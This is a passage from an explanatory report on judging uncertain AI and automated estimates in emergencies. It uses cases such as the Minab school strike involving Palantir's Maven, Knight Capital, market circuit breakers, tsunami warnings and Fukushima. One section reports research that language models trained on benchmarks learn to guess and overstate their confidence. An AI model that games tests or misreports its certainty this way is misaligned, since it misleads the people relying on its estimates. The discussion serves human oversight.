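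American records still listed the building as a military facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the note went unread. The satellite images also showed a playground and sports markings. The wall and the website are public record. The account of the databases comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg.

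People disagree most about the part AI played. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. According to Military Times, Maven classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. It includes Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

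One reading is that people caused the disaster and AI was incidental. Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame because they had fed Maven stale data that other humans had compiled. Palantir similarly said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

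On the other reading, AI contributed because people trusted it too much. According to Bloomberg's findings in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Outlook India adds that Central Command's staff apparently expected Maven to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because staff trusted the software to do a check that its maker says was not its function.

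The two readings are compatible. The record was wrong years before the strike, and people could have bombed the school from the same record without any AI. Whether AI made the error harder to catch depends on what the staff would have checked without Maven, which is unclear from the reporting. The New Indian Express also cautions that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system decided to attack the school.

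The official findings might settle more, but the Pentagon has withheld them. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of the delay. In October, according to The Straits Times, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, although it had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item, still described the causes as undisclosed. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the strike, which Washington denies, but how AI contributed is a separate question.

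A reviewer needs to know when someone last observed the relevant fact. Software may show a later date, such as when someone last opened the file or copied it to a new database. At Minab, a reviewer would have needed to know when anyone had last confirmed what the building was for. They could have checked the building's use by searching for the school's name or looking at a recent image.

How recent the data behind an estimate must be depends on how quickly the facts change. If a fire is advancing at three kilometres an hour, a map made from a 40-minute-old satellite image shows the front two kilometres behind its current position. A building's use may stay the same for decades, which makes an old record look safer to rely on than it is.

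The number of targets is a poor excuse for skipping such a check. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, which 20 people could finish in a little over four hours. The school was also a fixed building, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to begin the war, whereas someone who must respond to an incoming missile can't control how much time they have.

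### How common the danger is

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms from the fire detector described earlier were correct. If another detector gives a tenth as many false alarms but the event it detects is ten times rarer, its alarms are no more likely to be correct.

Suppose a danger is present in 1 of 10,000 cases, and the system detects 95 per cent of real dangers and gives 1 false alarm per 1,000 safe cases. In a million cases, it detects 95 of the 100 real dangers and gives about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

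Deciding which cases to count in a base rate can be hard. Very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so a base rate taken from all shipping would make the spring 2026 report look absurd. But if analysts already had reasons to suspect this ship, it is fairer to compare it with other ships under similar suspicion, and a larger share of those might carry something illegal. A reviewer who cannot choose between two base rates can try both and see whether the decision changes. In the example, about half of alarms are correct if the danger is ten times more common than assumed, and about 1 per cent are if it is ten times rarer.

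A danger that has never happened can still have a base rate above zero. Statisticians use a rough rule that if something has not happened in n similar, independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3 divided by n. After 300 false alarms and no real one, up to 1 per cent of such alarms could still be real. This limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and a war or a drought can change them quickly.

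A low base rate is also no reason to ignore an alarm. At 9 per cent, the probability of danger is nearly a thousand times what it was before the alarm. That may be enough for a town to take an easy precaution, but when the decision is whether to carry out an armed boarding of another country's ship, it is a reason to look for more evidence.

### Whether an independent source agrees

New evidence is easiest to add when the estimate is expressed as odds. After the alarm in the example, the odds that the danger is real are 95 to 1,000. Suppose a second sign then appears that is 20 times more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 1,900 to 1,000, or a probability of about 66 per cent.

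The absence of a sign can be just as informative as its presence. If a sign appears in 95 per cent of real dangers and 4.75 per cent of safe cases, it is 20 times as common in real dangers. When a reviewer looks for it and doesn't find it, the chance that the danger is real drops from 9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Multiplying by 20 is correct only if the second source is independent of the first. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong. For example, two fire cameras may both mistake the low sun for flames. The table keeps the same alarm and sign, but assumes that whatever caused some of the false alarms also produces the sign.

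| Share of false alarms with a cause that also produces the sign | Chance that the danger is real when both appear |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| One in ten | 39% |
| Half | 15% |
| Nine in ten | 9% |

A sign with the same cause as the alarm adds almost nothing, and even a small overlap in causes removes much of its value. A reviewer will rarely know the exact overlap, but can quickly ask what single fault would make both sources wrong. If two reports draw on one database, an old entry in it is enough to mislead both, as at Minab. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot drew on public records and secret intercepts but interpreted both itself, so one misreading could have made them seem to support each other.

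Astronomers found a good independent check in January 2004, when an asteroid appeared to be heading for the Earth. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman described the night in an account written soon afterwards. An automated search telescope had recorded four positions of a new object over about an hour. The Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, fitted a first orbit by computer and posted the object's predicted path online so that other observers could find it. Reiner Stoss, a German amateur, noticed that the object was predicted to become about 40 times brighter by the next day. Since brightness varies roughly with the inverse square of distance, the object would have to be about six times closer by then.

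Orbit specialists worked out that the asteroid, later named 2004 AS1, could hit Earth within days. Steven Chesley of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory put the chance at about one in four. The asteroid seemed to be about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a local area. The astronomers debated by email whom to tell and whether to wait for another observation. The International Astronomical Union offered expert review of impact predictions, but the review could take up to 72 hours, and the asteroid might have struck by then.

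They knew exactly where the claim had come from and that it was weak. Four positions over an hour show which way an object is moving but barely narrow down its distance, because a small asteroid nearby and a large one far away can trace almost the same line across the sky. Chesley had to base his figure on the range of orbits that fitted these few points. A 30-metre asteroid hits the Earth perhaps once in a century or two, so a reviewer who gave full weight to that base rate would have estimated a much lower chance of impact.

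Observers could check for an impact without settling that argument, because if the asteroid was about to hit, it had to be in a particular patch of sky that night. Clouds blocked many of them, but Brian Warner, an amateur in Colorado, had a clear view and found the patch empty, which ruled out an impact. The asteroid turned out to be about 500 metres across and passed some 12 million kilometres away, about 30 times the distance to the Moon.

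Warner's check was quick because the astronomers had first asked what else would be true if the estimate was right. He also used a different telescope and new data. Another expert refitting the same four positions would have had the same problem with distance. Although the Minor Planet Center's original estimate came from conventional orbit software that did not use machine learning, the method also works for a language model's claim, provided the claim predicts something a person can observe.

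A second language model can answer in seconds, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes, which makes it a weaker check than an independent source. A 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues examined errors in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves.

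Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent and each error were a random choice among three wrong answers, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time. If instead the second model were wrong on half the questions the first got wrong, and they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong, an agreed answer would be wrong about 3.4 per cent of the time. The second model still helps, but the remaining risk is about eight times what someone who assumed independence would expect.

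In an emergency, the two models may share more errors, because both usually receive the same documents and the same question. If the cargo manifest uses an ambiguous trade name, both may misread it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right, though disagreement is a good reason to stop and check. The second model is more useful for finding the line in the manifest that identifies the cargo, so that a person can read it.

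### Whether the system was tested on cases like this

A reviewer with no second source may rely on the system's own confidence. But a language model often generates its stated confidence as text, in the same way as the rest of its answer.

Humanity's Last Exam tested leading models in early 2025 on very hard questions from specialists and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The models got fewer than one in ten right and were usually very confident. On the paper's measure, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. This overstates the problem for everyday use, because the exam kept only questions that earlier models had failed. But it shows that a model's confidence may not fall when questions become too hard for it, and an emergency can raise such questions.

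Other results are more encouraging. Yoon and colleagues compared six models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. They may still be poorly calibrated, however, and the study used test questions with known answers, which is a different task from making an estimate from a half-read manifest during a war.

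In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offered an explanation for the overconfidence. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by leaving a question unanswered. Training models to do well on these tests therefore encourages guessing. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce overconfidence by penalising confident errors, and stated confidence may become more useful in later models.

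Human readers can add to the error. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and judge how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged better when the explanations expressed a level of uncertainty that matched the model's internal confidence. A reviewer with three minutes therefore has reason not to trust an estimate more just because its explanation is long.

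An organisation can test a model's stated confidence by collecting 100 past cases from its own work in which the model gave 90 per cent confidence, and counting how many answers were correct. If 90 were correct, the true rate for such cases is probably between 83 and 95 per cent. The organisation would have to repeat the test when it changed the model.

A system can do well in testing and still give the reviewer a wrong estimate. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly. If 900 of the cases were routine and it got 97 per cent of those right, it got only 27 of the 100 unusual ones right. Unusual cases are the ones that people rush to a commander, and on those the system has a 27 per cent chance of being correct, despite its 90 per cent average.

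A good average across many decisions can hide errors in individual ones. If 99 per cent of the records behind 1,000 targets were up to date, a report on the whole list would look excellent, but ten targets would still have stale data and the average would not show which ten.

A test may also have measured the wrong thing. Military Times reports, citing Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy. That is worrying, but a perfect score would not have protected the school in Minab, because the building was where the records put it and the mistake was about who used it.

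A reviewer who can learn nothing else about a case should start with the system's average performance on the most similar past cases. He should then ask what makes this case different, such as a new type of sensor, a language the testers left out or a question that combines several tasks. If nobody knows whether the system works on such cases, he should treat the output as a lead to follow up and ignore its stated confidence.

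## Choosing an action that can be undone

People who cannot confirm an estimate in time can often take a step that gives some protection now and leaves the larger decision for later. Such a step is a provisional action if it expires or if someone must reconsider it at a fixed time.

In the warehouse example where moving the stock costs £10,000, acting at once gains £20,000 on average and waiting for the hydrologist gains £19,250. Suppose the most valuable pallets hold £60,000 of the £100,000 of stock and staff can move them for £3,000. Moving those pallets now, and the rest only if the hydrologist confirms the forecast, raises the average gain to about £21,600. If she rejects the forecast, the firm has spent £3,000 instead of £10,000.

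Splitting the action does not always help. If every pallet were worth the same, moving half of them first would yield about £19,600, which is better than waiting but worse than acting at once. A partial step beats both when it secures more than its share of the benefit, or when it makes the rest of the action faster. It can take several forms:

- Prepare: a hospital calls in its stroke team while a radiologist reads the scan.
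- Pause: an exchange stops trading in one company's shares for five minutes.
- Restrict: a bank caps transfers from an account that software has flagged, instead of freezing it.
- Act in part: a town evacuates the streets nearest the river.
- Act with an expiry date: a judge forbids a demolition for 14 days.

A patrol vessel could have followed the Chinese ship at a distance while somebody read the cargo manifest. The US could still have boarded the ship later, though following it would have caused some friction with China if the report was false.

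### Pausing a market

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's markets, then worked with the exchanges to prevent a recurrence, as the SEC (2019) recounts. They began with simple pauses for individual shares and later replaced these with a rule called limit up-limit down. It runs on a fixed formula and does not learn. The LULD Plan's website describes these steps:

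1. Two data processors average a share's price over the previous five minutes.
2. They set a band on each side of that average, usually 5 per cent for large companies and 10 per cent for others. If a large company's shares averaged $40, the bands would be at $38 and $42.
3. Exchanges may not carry out trades outside the bands.
4. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to the lower band, or the highest offer from a buyer rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown starts. It ends without a halt if traders fill or withdraw all the orders at that price.
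5. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. Trading then resumes.

A trading pause can begin before anyone decides whether the price is right. A dip that lasts a few seconds may come from a typing error or a brief shortage of buyers, while a longer one may reflect real news. The Federal Register (2014) gives this distinction as the reason for the pause. If the company really is worth less, its shares can keep falling after the pause, so a false alarm delays traders by only a few minutes.

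Those minutes add up when many alarms go off at once. The rule halted trading 1,529 times on 24 August 2015, according to an executive at the exchange operator Bats quoted by Markets Media. The exchanges made plans to reduce the number of pauses.

A pause can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. In January 2016 China began halting its whole stock market for 15 minutes when a leading share index moved 5 per cent, and closing it for the day when the index moved 7 per cent. On two of the first four trading days, the index fell 5 per cent, triggering the halt, and the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming. Many economists think traders rushed to sell before the market closed for the day. Regulators suspended the scheme after those four days. The American pause is probably less likely to cause a rush because it is short and affects one company's shares at a time.

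### Cancelling what has already happened

Exchanges can also cancel trades at plainly wrong prices. For trades made away from the exchanges, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* lets a senior official of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, do this without waiting for a request. The official should normally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and never later than the start of trading the next day. IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* gives a broker on that exchange 30 minutes to ask for a review. The deadlines are short because someone who bought shares at the wrong price may soon sell them on, and cancelling only the first trade would then leave that person owing shares they do not have.

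The bands are hard to reconcile with the power to cancel trades. When the exchanges first proposed the bands, some commenters asked them to treat trades inside the bands as final, according to the exchange MIAX Pearl (2022). The exchanges later adopted roughly that position, and officials can now cancel a trade made in normal hours mainly when the bands were missing or failed. The bands were missing in January 2023, when the New York Stock Exchange opened some shares without their usual auctions. The first trades had no bands because the formula needed a first price, according to the exchange's statement, published by Markets Media. The exchange later cancelled trades on its own initiative.

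The safeguard itself failed on 3 June 2024, when a software change at the organisation that publishes the bands led the New York exchange to halt trading in about 40 stocks by mistake, Fortune (2024) reported. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appeared to drop from about $622,000 to $185.

*Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024) gives the clearest account of what followed. It is a letter to the SEC from Milan Galik, chief executive of Interactive Brokers, whose customers were among those who lost money. According to Galik, the exchange halted Berkshire for nearly two hours but left the false $185 on display as the latest price. Small investors placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered, presumably expecting $185. Trading reopened at $648,000, and the price reached $741,971 in 98 seconds. The bands did not stop the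 rise, partly because they depended on an average that rose with the price.

The exchange cancelled trades at or below $603,718.30 (Fortune, 2024), about 3 per cent below the price before the fault. Trades 19 per cent above the pre-fault price stood because they were inside the bands. Galik wants exchanges to regain the power to cancel such trades in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only when most of them agree. Everyone who trades in a fast market would then be less certain that their trades would stand. His criticism of the halt is harder to answer. The exchange had two hours to correct the false price on display before reopening but did not, and many of those customers might have withdrawn their orders if it had.

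### Knight Capital and the missing stop

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its automated system kept sending orders for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports these findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and no one checked the work. Old code on that server kept sending orders after it had already bought or sold what customers wanted. The system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 companies' shares.

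Knight had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system sending the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

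Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it ran. In one attempt, they misjudged which change had caused the trouble and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old fault on those servers too. Reversing the latest change is a natural first response to a failure, and it did work in June 2024, when the publisher of the price bands switched to a backup centre running a different version.

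Disconnecting the system would have stopped the losses whatever the cause. Knight would have turned away some business that morning, but it was losing about $10 million a minute. If the losses grew evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies if they lost too much. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the order system and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

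Cancelling trades recovered little of the loss, because the New York Stock Exchange voided trades in only six companies' shares, those whose prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. The loss pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight's software followed fixed instructions, so engineers could eventually trace the fault line by line. When an AI system that sends orders or messages by itself goes wrong, a company's staff may need much longer to find out why. They have even more reason to practise stopping the system before they understand the problem, and to decide who can stop it without asking permission.

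### Acting before a hearing

Courts have long had to decide whether to act on one person's account before anyone has tested it. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side, for example to stop a company from destroying documents. US law also lets the Attorney General start some surveillance before a judge approves it. Both procedures deal with claims made by people, but an organisation could copy their conditions when acting on an unreviewed AI estimate.

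| | Restraining order without notice | Emergency intelligence surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | A judge, on sworn facts from one side | The Attorney General, who must inform a judge at the time |
| When | Irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard | There is no time to obtain an order, and the facts would justify one |
| Deadline for review | A hearing as soon as possible; the order expires within 14 days unless extended | An application to the judge within 7 days |
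| If approval is refused | The restraint ends, and the applicant may have to pay for the harm it did | Surveillance stops, and the government mostly cannot use what it learned |

The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*, which closely follows the rule for other federal courts, requires a judge who issues a restraining order without notice to record the date and hour, the injury, and the reason for not giving notice. The applicant's lawyer must certify any attempts to contact the other side. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the person who obtained the order must argue for a longer one at the hearing, or the court must dissolve the original. The other side can give two days' notice and ask the court to lift the order. The applicant also puts up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, though the federal government is exempt.

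The surveillance power comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The U.S. Code's *§ 1805. Issuance of order* bars the government from using the results as evidence in any trial or official proceeding if the judge refuses an order or seven days pass without one. In either case, officials also need an American's consent to use information about that person in any other way, unless it indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. An official who acts on weak grounds therefore risks losing the use of most of the information collected.

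It is unclear how strict the later review is. From 1979 to 2012, the surveillance court refused only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications, emergency or not. Officials may send only strong cases, and judges often ask for changes before approving one, so the low number of refusals does not prove that the review is lax. But the court usually hears only the government's side. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the supporting files for 25 applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them. The department later judged nearly all of the errors immaterial. A reviewer who sees only the file prepared by the person who acted may miss what that person left out, so somebody should have the job of arguing against the action.

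### Tsunami warnings

A tsunami warning is provisional because forecasters must issue it before they know how large the earthquake was. The Japan Meteorological Agency aims to send one about three minutes after an earthquake near the coast. Its computers estimate the location and magnitude from the first shaking, then look up the expected wave heights in stored simulations. The agency revises the forecast as better measurements arrive. Both cases below involved conventional software whose first estimate was too low.

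| | Japan, 11 March 2011 | Kamchatka, Russia, 30 July 2025 (warnings in Japan) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of magnitude | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Later estimate | 9.0 | 8.7 to 8.8 |
| First forecast of wave height | 6 metres in Miyagi, 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima | Up to 1 metre |
| First increase | After 28 minutes | After 75 minutes |
| Arrival of the waves | Large waves in about half an hour on the nearest coasts | About two hours |

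In 2011 the rupture went on for minutes, and the agency's quick method could not measure an earthquake that large. At 3:14 p.m. the agency raised its forecast to more than 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate. Four minutes later, a wave of at least 8 metres reached Ofunato, in Iwate. Power cuts had shut off televisions and some loudspeakers, and people who had already left home or were helping neighbours were hard to reach. The agency later concluded that its first forecast of 3 metres had probably led some residents to trust their sea walls and delay leaving. More than 18,000 people died or went missing in the disaster, though no one can say how many of them a better first forecast would have saved.

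The 2025 earthquake was much farther from Japan. The agency first issued an advisory, its lowest level, and raised it to a warning of waves up to 3 metres before the first ones reached Hokkaido. Electricity and telephones were working, so people could hear the warning and act on it, and officials advised about two million people to evacuate. The highest wave measured in Japan was about 1.3 metres, so the revised forecast was too high for most places. Distance explains much of the difference, so 2025 is weak evidence that the agency had become better at revising warnings for earthquakes close to shore.

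The agency changed its first message after 2011. Since 2013, if an earthquake near Japan is too large to measure quickly, the agency has assumed the worst case for that area and described the expected wave as "huge" instead of giving a height. This avoids reassuring people with a low number in the first minutes. Japan has had no comparable earthquake offshore since, so the new wording is untested in the situation it was designed for.

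### When undoing does not restore what was lost

Cancelling an order does not always reverse its effects. In July 2025 a woman in Mie prefecture died when her car went off a cliff as she drove to safety from a tsunami that did little damage in Japan. Officials later let people return to the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant, but the 2011 evacuation had already killed frail patients. Before choosing a provisional action, it helps to ask what effects would remain if someone cancelled it an hour later. At the warehouse, staff would be tired and some boxes would be upstairs. At a hospital that takes patients off ventilators to evacuate them, several could die, so the evacuation needs as careful a review as a permanent step.

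Compensation can repair some of the damage, but it cannot help someone who has died. Restraining orders come with a deposit to cover such compensation, though there is little evidence on whether deposits deter weak applications. In June 2024 the New York exchange compensated some firms, but Galik still put the losses of traders, brokers and the exchange at tens of millions of dollars.

People also tend to stick with their first decisions. In an experiment published in 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen one part for an earlier investment, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of a further $20 million. Students who took over after someone else had made the same bad investment gave it about $9 million. Staw and two colleagues later studied 132 Californian banks over nine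 years and found that banks were quicker to admit bad loans after their senior managers changed. These studies concern investments over months or years, but they support giving the review to someone who did not make the first decision.

There is also a case for having the person who made the first decision decide whether to extend it. Since 2024 the U.S. Code has required that, where practicable, the judge who approved surveillance of an American also decide on any extension. That judge knows the file, and officials cannot look for a more lenient one. An organisation with enough staff can combine knowledge of the case with a fresh judgment by having the first decision-maker explain the case and a colleague decide it. The colleague should ask whether they would start the action today on the present evidence, since asking whether to stop it makes continuing the default.

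An expiry date does little if renewal is easy. In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran. American emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and every president since has renewed this one. Lawmakers can also extend time limits. The U.S. Statutes at Large show that in 1978 the Attorney General had 24 hours to apply to a judge after starting emergency surveillance. Congress extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The extra time may have improved the reviews by allowing more careful applications, but it also allowed a week of surveillance without review.

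Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless Parliament extends it, which it can do by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 per cent of members. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead used an ordinary disaster law that let a minister extend the measures a month at a time, and they lasted two years. The constitutional limits did not restrain the government because officials had an easier way to get many of the same powers. Anyone who sets a limit on provisional action should check whether other procedures would allow the same action.

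Renewal can be reasonable when evidence supports it. Limit up-limit down began as a pilot in 2012 and became permanent in 2019, after years of data and repeated amendments. American exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, with temporary bands generally 20 per cent beyond reference prices from earlier that day, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). In their proposal, published by the LULD Plan, the exchanges commit to collecting data on overnight trading and using it to design new protections. Whoever decides whether to keep the bands should then have a record of how often the bands stopped an error and how often they interrupted a genuine price change.

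## Agreeing triggers before the emergency

The warehouse manager and the hydrologist could have had their discussion in the spring, before any flood threatened. For the £10,000 move, they would have found that staff should move the stock without a review if the forecast chance of flooding is above about 28 per cent, do nothing if it is below 1.5 per cent, and call the hydrologist if it is in between. If those figures were on a card by the telephone, whoever was on duty would only have to check the forecast against them.

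The figures on the card are triggers. In disaster aid, according to PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, a trigger combines a danger level with a probability. When a forecast exceeds both, it starts planned actions and releases the money for them. Experts still decide what the trigger should be, but they do so beforehand, when they have time to study past cases, argue, and consult the people a mistake would harm. During the emergency, staff only check whether a forecast or reading has crossed the threshold. This is usually quick, but nobody reconsiders the threshold at that point, so a mistake in it affects every emergency until someone finds it.

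### Fifteen minutes to declare an emergency

American nuclear plants adopted their present procedure after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when staff took almost three hours to declare an emergency. Each plant now has a list of emergency action levels. These are events or instrument readings, such as high pressure in the building around the reactor, that put an accident into one of four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency or general emergency. Each class has its own response. At an alert, for example, the plant may staff its emergency centres as a precaution, according to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level*.

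The NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requires a plant's operator to agree the first set of levels with state and local governments and to review them with those governments every year. The NRC must approve them too. Its rule then sets these time limits:

| Step | Time allowed | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff classify and declare the emergency | 15 minutes | When the readings are available to the operators |
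| The plant notifies state and local authorities | 15 minutes | At the declaration |
| The authorities alert people nearby | About 15 minutes, as a design goal | When they learn that the situation is urgent |

NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) turned the time limit for declaring an emergency from guidance into a requirement. The time runs from "the availability of indications to plant operators", even if nobody has noticed them. Staff may not use it "as a grace period to attempt to restore plant conditions" and avoid declaring. Engineers who believe they are minutes from restarting a pump have a reason to wait, and sometimes they would be right, but if they were wrong, the authorities would have lost that time. Staff can still put urgent safety work first, provided the delay does not deny the authorities the chance to protect the public.

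A general emergency means that the reactor core is melting or about to melt and the containment could fail, or that attackers have taken control of the plant. Nobody has to measure a release or calculate a dose before the plant recommends protective action to the governor or another official, who decides. In current practice, that action begins promptly within about 10 miles of the plant. A dose calculation needs an estimate of how much radioactive material will escape, which may not exist until the material is in the air. The reactor's condition is an earlier sign, and the control room's instruments can usually show it.

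The 15-minute limit for notifying the authorities comes from a 1975 study, according to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025). The study assumed that a release could start 30 minutes after an accident began. If every step in the table took its full time, the public would hear of the danger 45 minutes after the readings appeared, at least 15 minutes after the fastest release had started. The limits therefore leave no time for a separate expert review, and in the worst case staff would have to act faster than the limits require. More recent studies suggest that a release would take longer than 30 minutes to start, and the NRC has agreed to reconsider the timing.

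The NRC is also reconsidering the action. In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to require that protective actions be likely to do more good than harm. He argued that moving people away for a long time might kill more of them than radiation would. An opponent replied that the NRC should expand evacuation planning, and that the petition would reduce what the industry owes accident victims. The NRC denied that liability would change and took up McKenna's points in its review of the rules.

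The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep predetermined action for the most severe accidents, where officials have little time or must coordinate several jurisdictions. Where there is ample time, officials could base their decisions on actual conditions. The zone for predetermined action would generally extend 2 to 10 miles, depending on the reactor. The question of how readily to evacuate is still open six years after McKenna's petition, and officials could not have settled it in the 15 minutes after an alarm.

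### SPEEDI at Fukushima

Japan's nuclear emergency plan relied on dose forecasts from SPEEDI, a conventional simulation that predicted where radioactive material would travel. A second system was supposed to estimate the size of the release from sensors at the plant and send it to SPEEDI. Officials would then compare the predicted doses with thresholds for sheltering and evacuation. In March 2011, the earthquake and tsunami cut the power and data links at Fukushima Daiichi, so SPEEDI's operators did not know how much radioactive material was escaping or when.

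The dose that someone receives at a given place is roughly a sum over the hours of the accident:

dose = Q₁d₁ + Q₂d₂ + Q₃d₃ + …

Here Q₁ is the amount released in the first hour, and d₁ is the dose that one unit released in that hour would eventually deliver at that place. SPEEDI could calculate each d from the terrain and the weather forecast. For Q, the operators entered a release of one unit an hour, starting on the first afternoon. The resulting maps showed which way a release in a particular hour would drift, but not whether one was happening. The real releases came in bursts while the wind kept changing.

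Many officials had these maps. The centre that ran SPEEDI for the science ministry sent them to the ministry, the nuclear regulator and Fukushima prefecture, where staff deleted most of the e-mails. Some results reached the prime minister's office building, but nobody passed them to him. The ministry gave forecasts to American forces from 14 March, but the Japanese public did not see a SPEEDI map until 23 March. The Japan Times criticised the ministry's own inquiry for failing to establish whether officials had discussed publishing the results (*SPEEDI report deepens suspicions*, 2012).

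The government instead set evacuation zones by distance from the plant. At 9:23 p.m. on 11 March it ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave. It extended the order to 10 kilometres the next morning and to 20 kilometres that evening. Thousands of people from the town of Namie went north-west to the district of Tsushima, and on 15 March the wind carried the heaviest fallout in that direction.

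Investigators disagreed about whether the maps could have kept them away. ICANPS's *Final Report*, by the government-appointed investigation committee, concluded that towns could have used the maps to choose a better time and direction to leave. Two other official and independent reports also concluded that the government should have used SPEEDI. NAIIC (2012), the commission that reported to Japan's parliament, disagreed because forecasts without release data were too unreliable to determine evacuation zones. It added that people had misunderstood the map published on 23 March. Experts had made that map by working backwards from radiation measured after the releases, so nobody could have produced it in time to warn Namie.

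Much of this disagreement arises because NAIIC and ICANPS considered different decisions that SPEEDI might support. An official deciding whether a town should leave needs to know Q, and NAIIC was right about that. A family that is already packing can benefit from d alone, because it is safer to drive across the wind than along it. ICANPS has the better case there, but a map for one hour could only help someone choose a road for that hour. A town that chose its shelter from the map of 12 March might still have been in the plume three days later.

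Japan's nuclear regulator, set up in 2012, decided in 2014 not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions. Under its current scheme, people within about 5 kilometres of a plant leave when the reactor's condition reaches a set level. Farther out, officials act mainly on measured radiation. The government has since let prefectures use dispersion forecasts at their own discretion.

An AI forecast can lose its data in the same way, since the disaster it predicts may destroy the sensors it depends on. A plan that uses the forecast as a trigger needs a second condition that staff can still observe when the forecast fails, so that they don't have to improvise.

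### Patients who could not travel

Futaba Hospital stood about 4.5 kilometres from the Fukushima plant. On 12 March buses took away 209 patients, mostly those who could walk, and left about 130 behind. On 14 March rescuers put 34 of the remaining patients on buses with 98 residents of a nearby nursing home. Many were bedridden. They travelled for about ten hours to a school with no medical equipment. Some died on the way or soon after arriving.

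NAIIC counted at least 60 deaths by the end of March among people from hospitals and care homes within 20 kilometres of the plant. No member of the public died of acute radiation sickness. The harm continued after the first journeys. Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma and found that their death rate was about 2.7 times higher after the evacuation than before. The increase differed widely between the homes, which suggests that care and preparation affected who survived.

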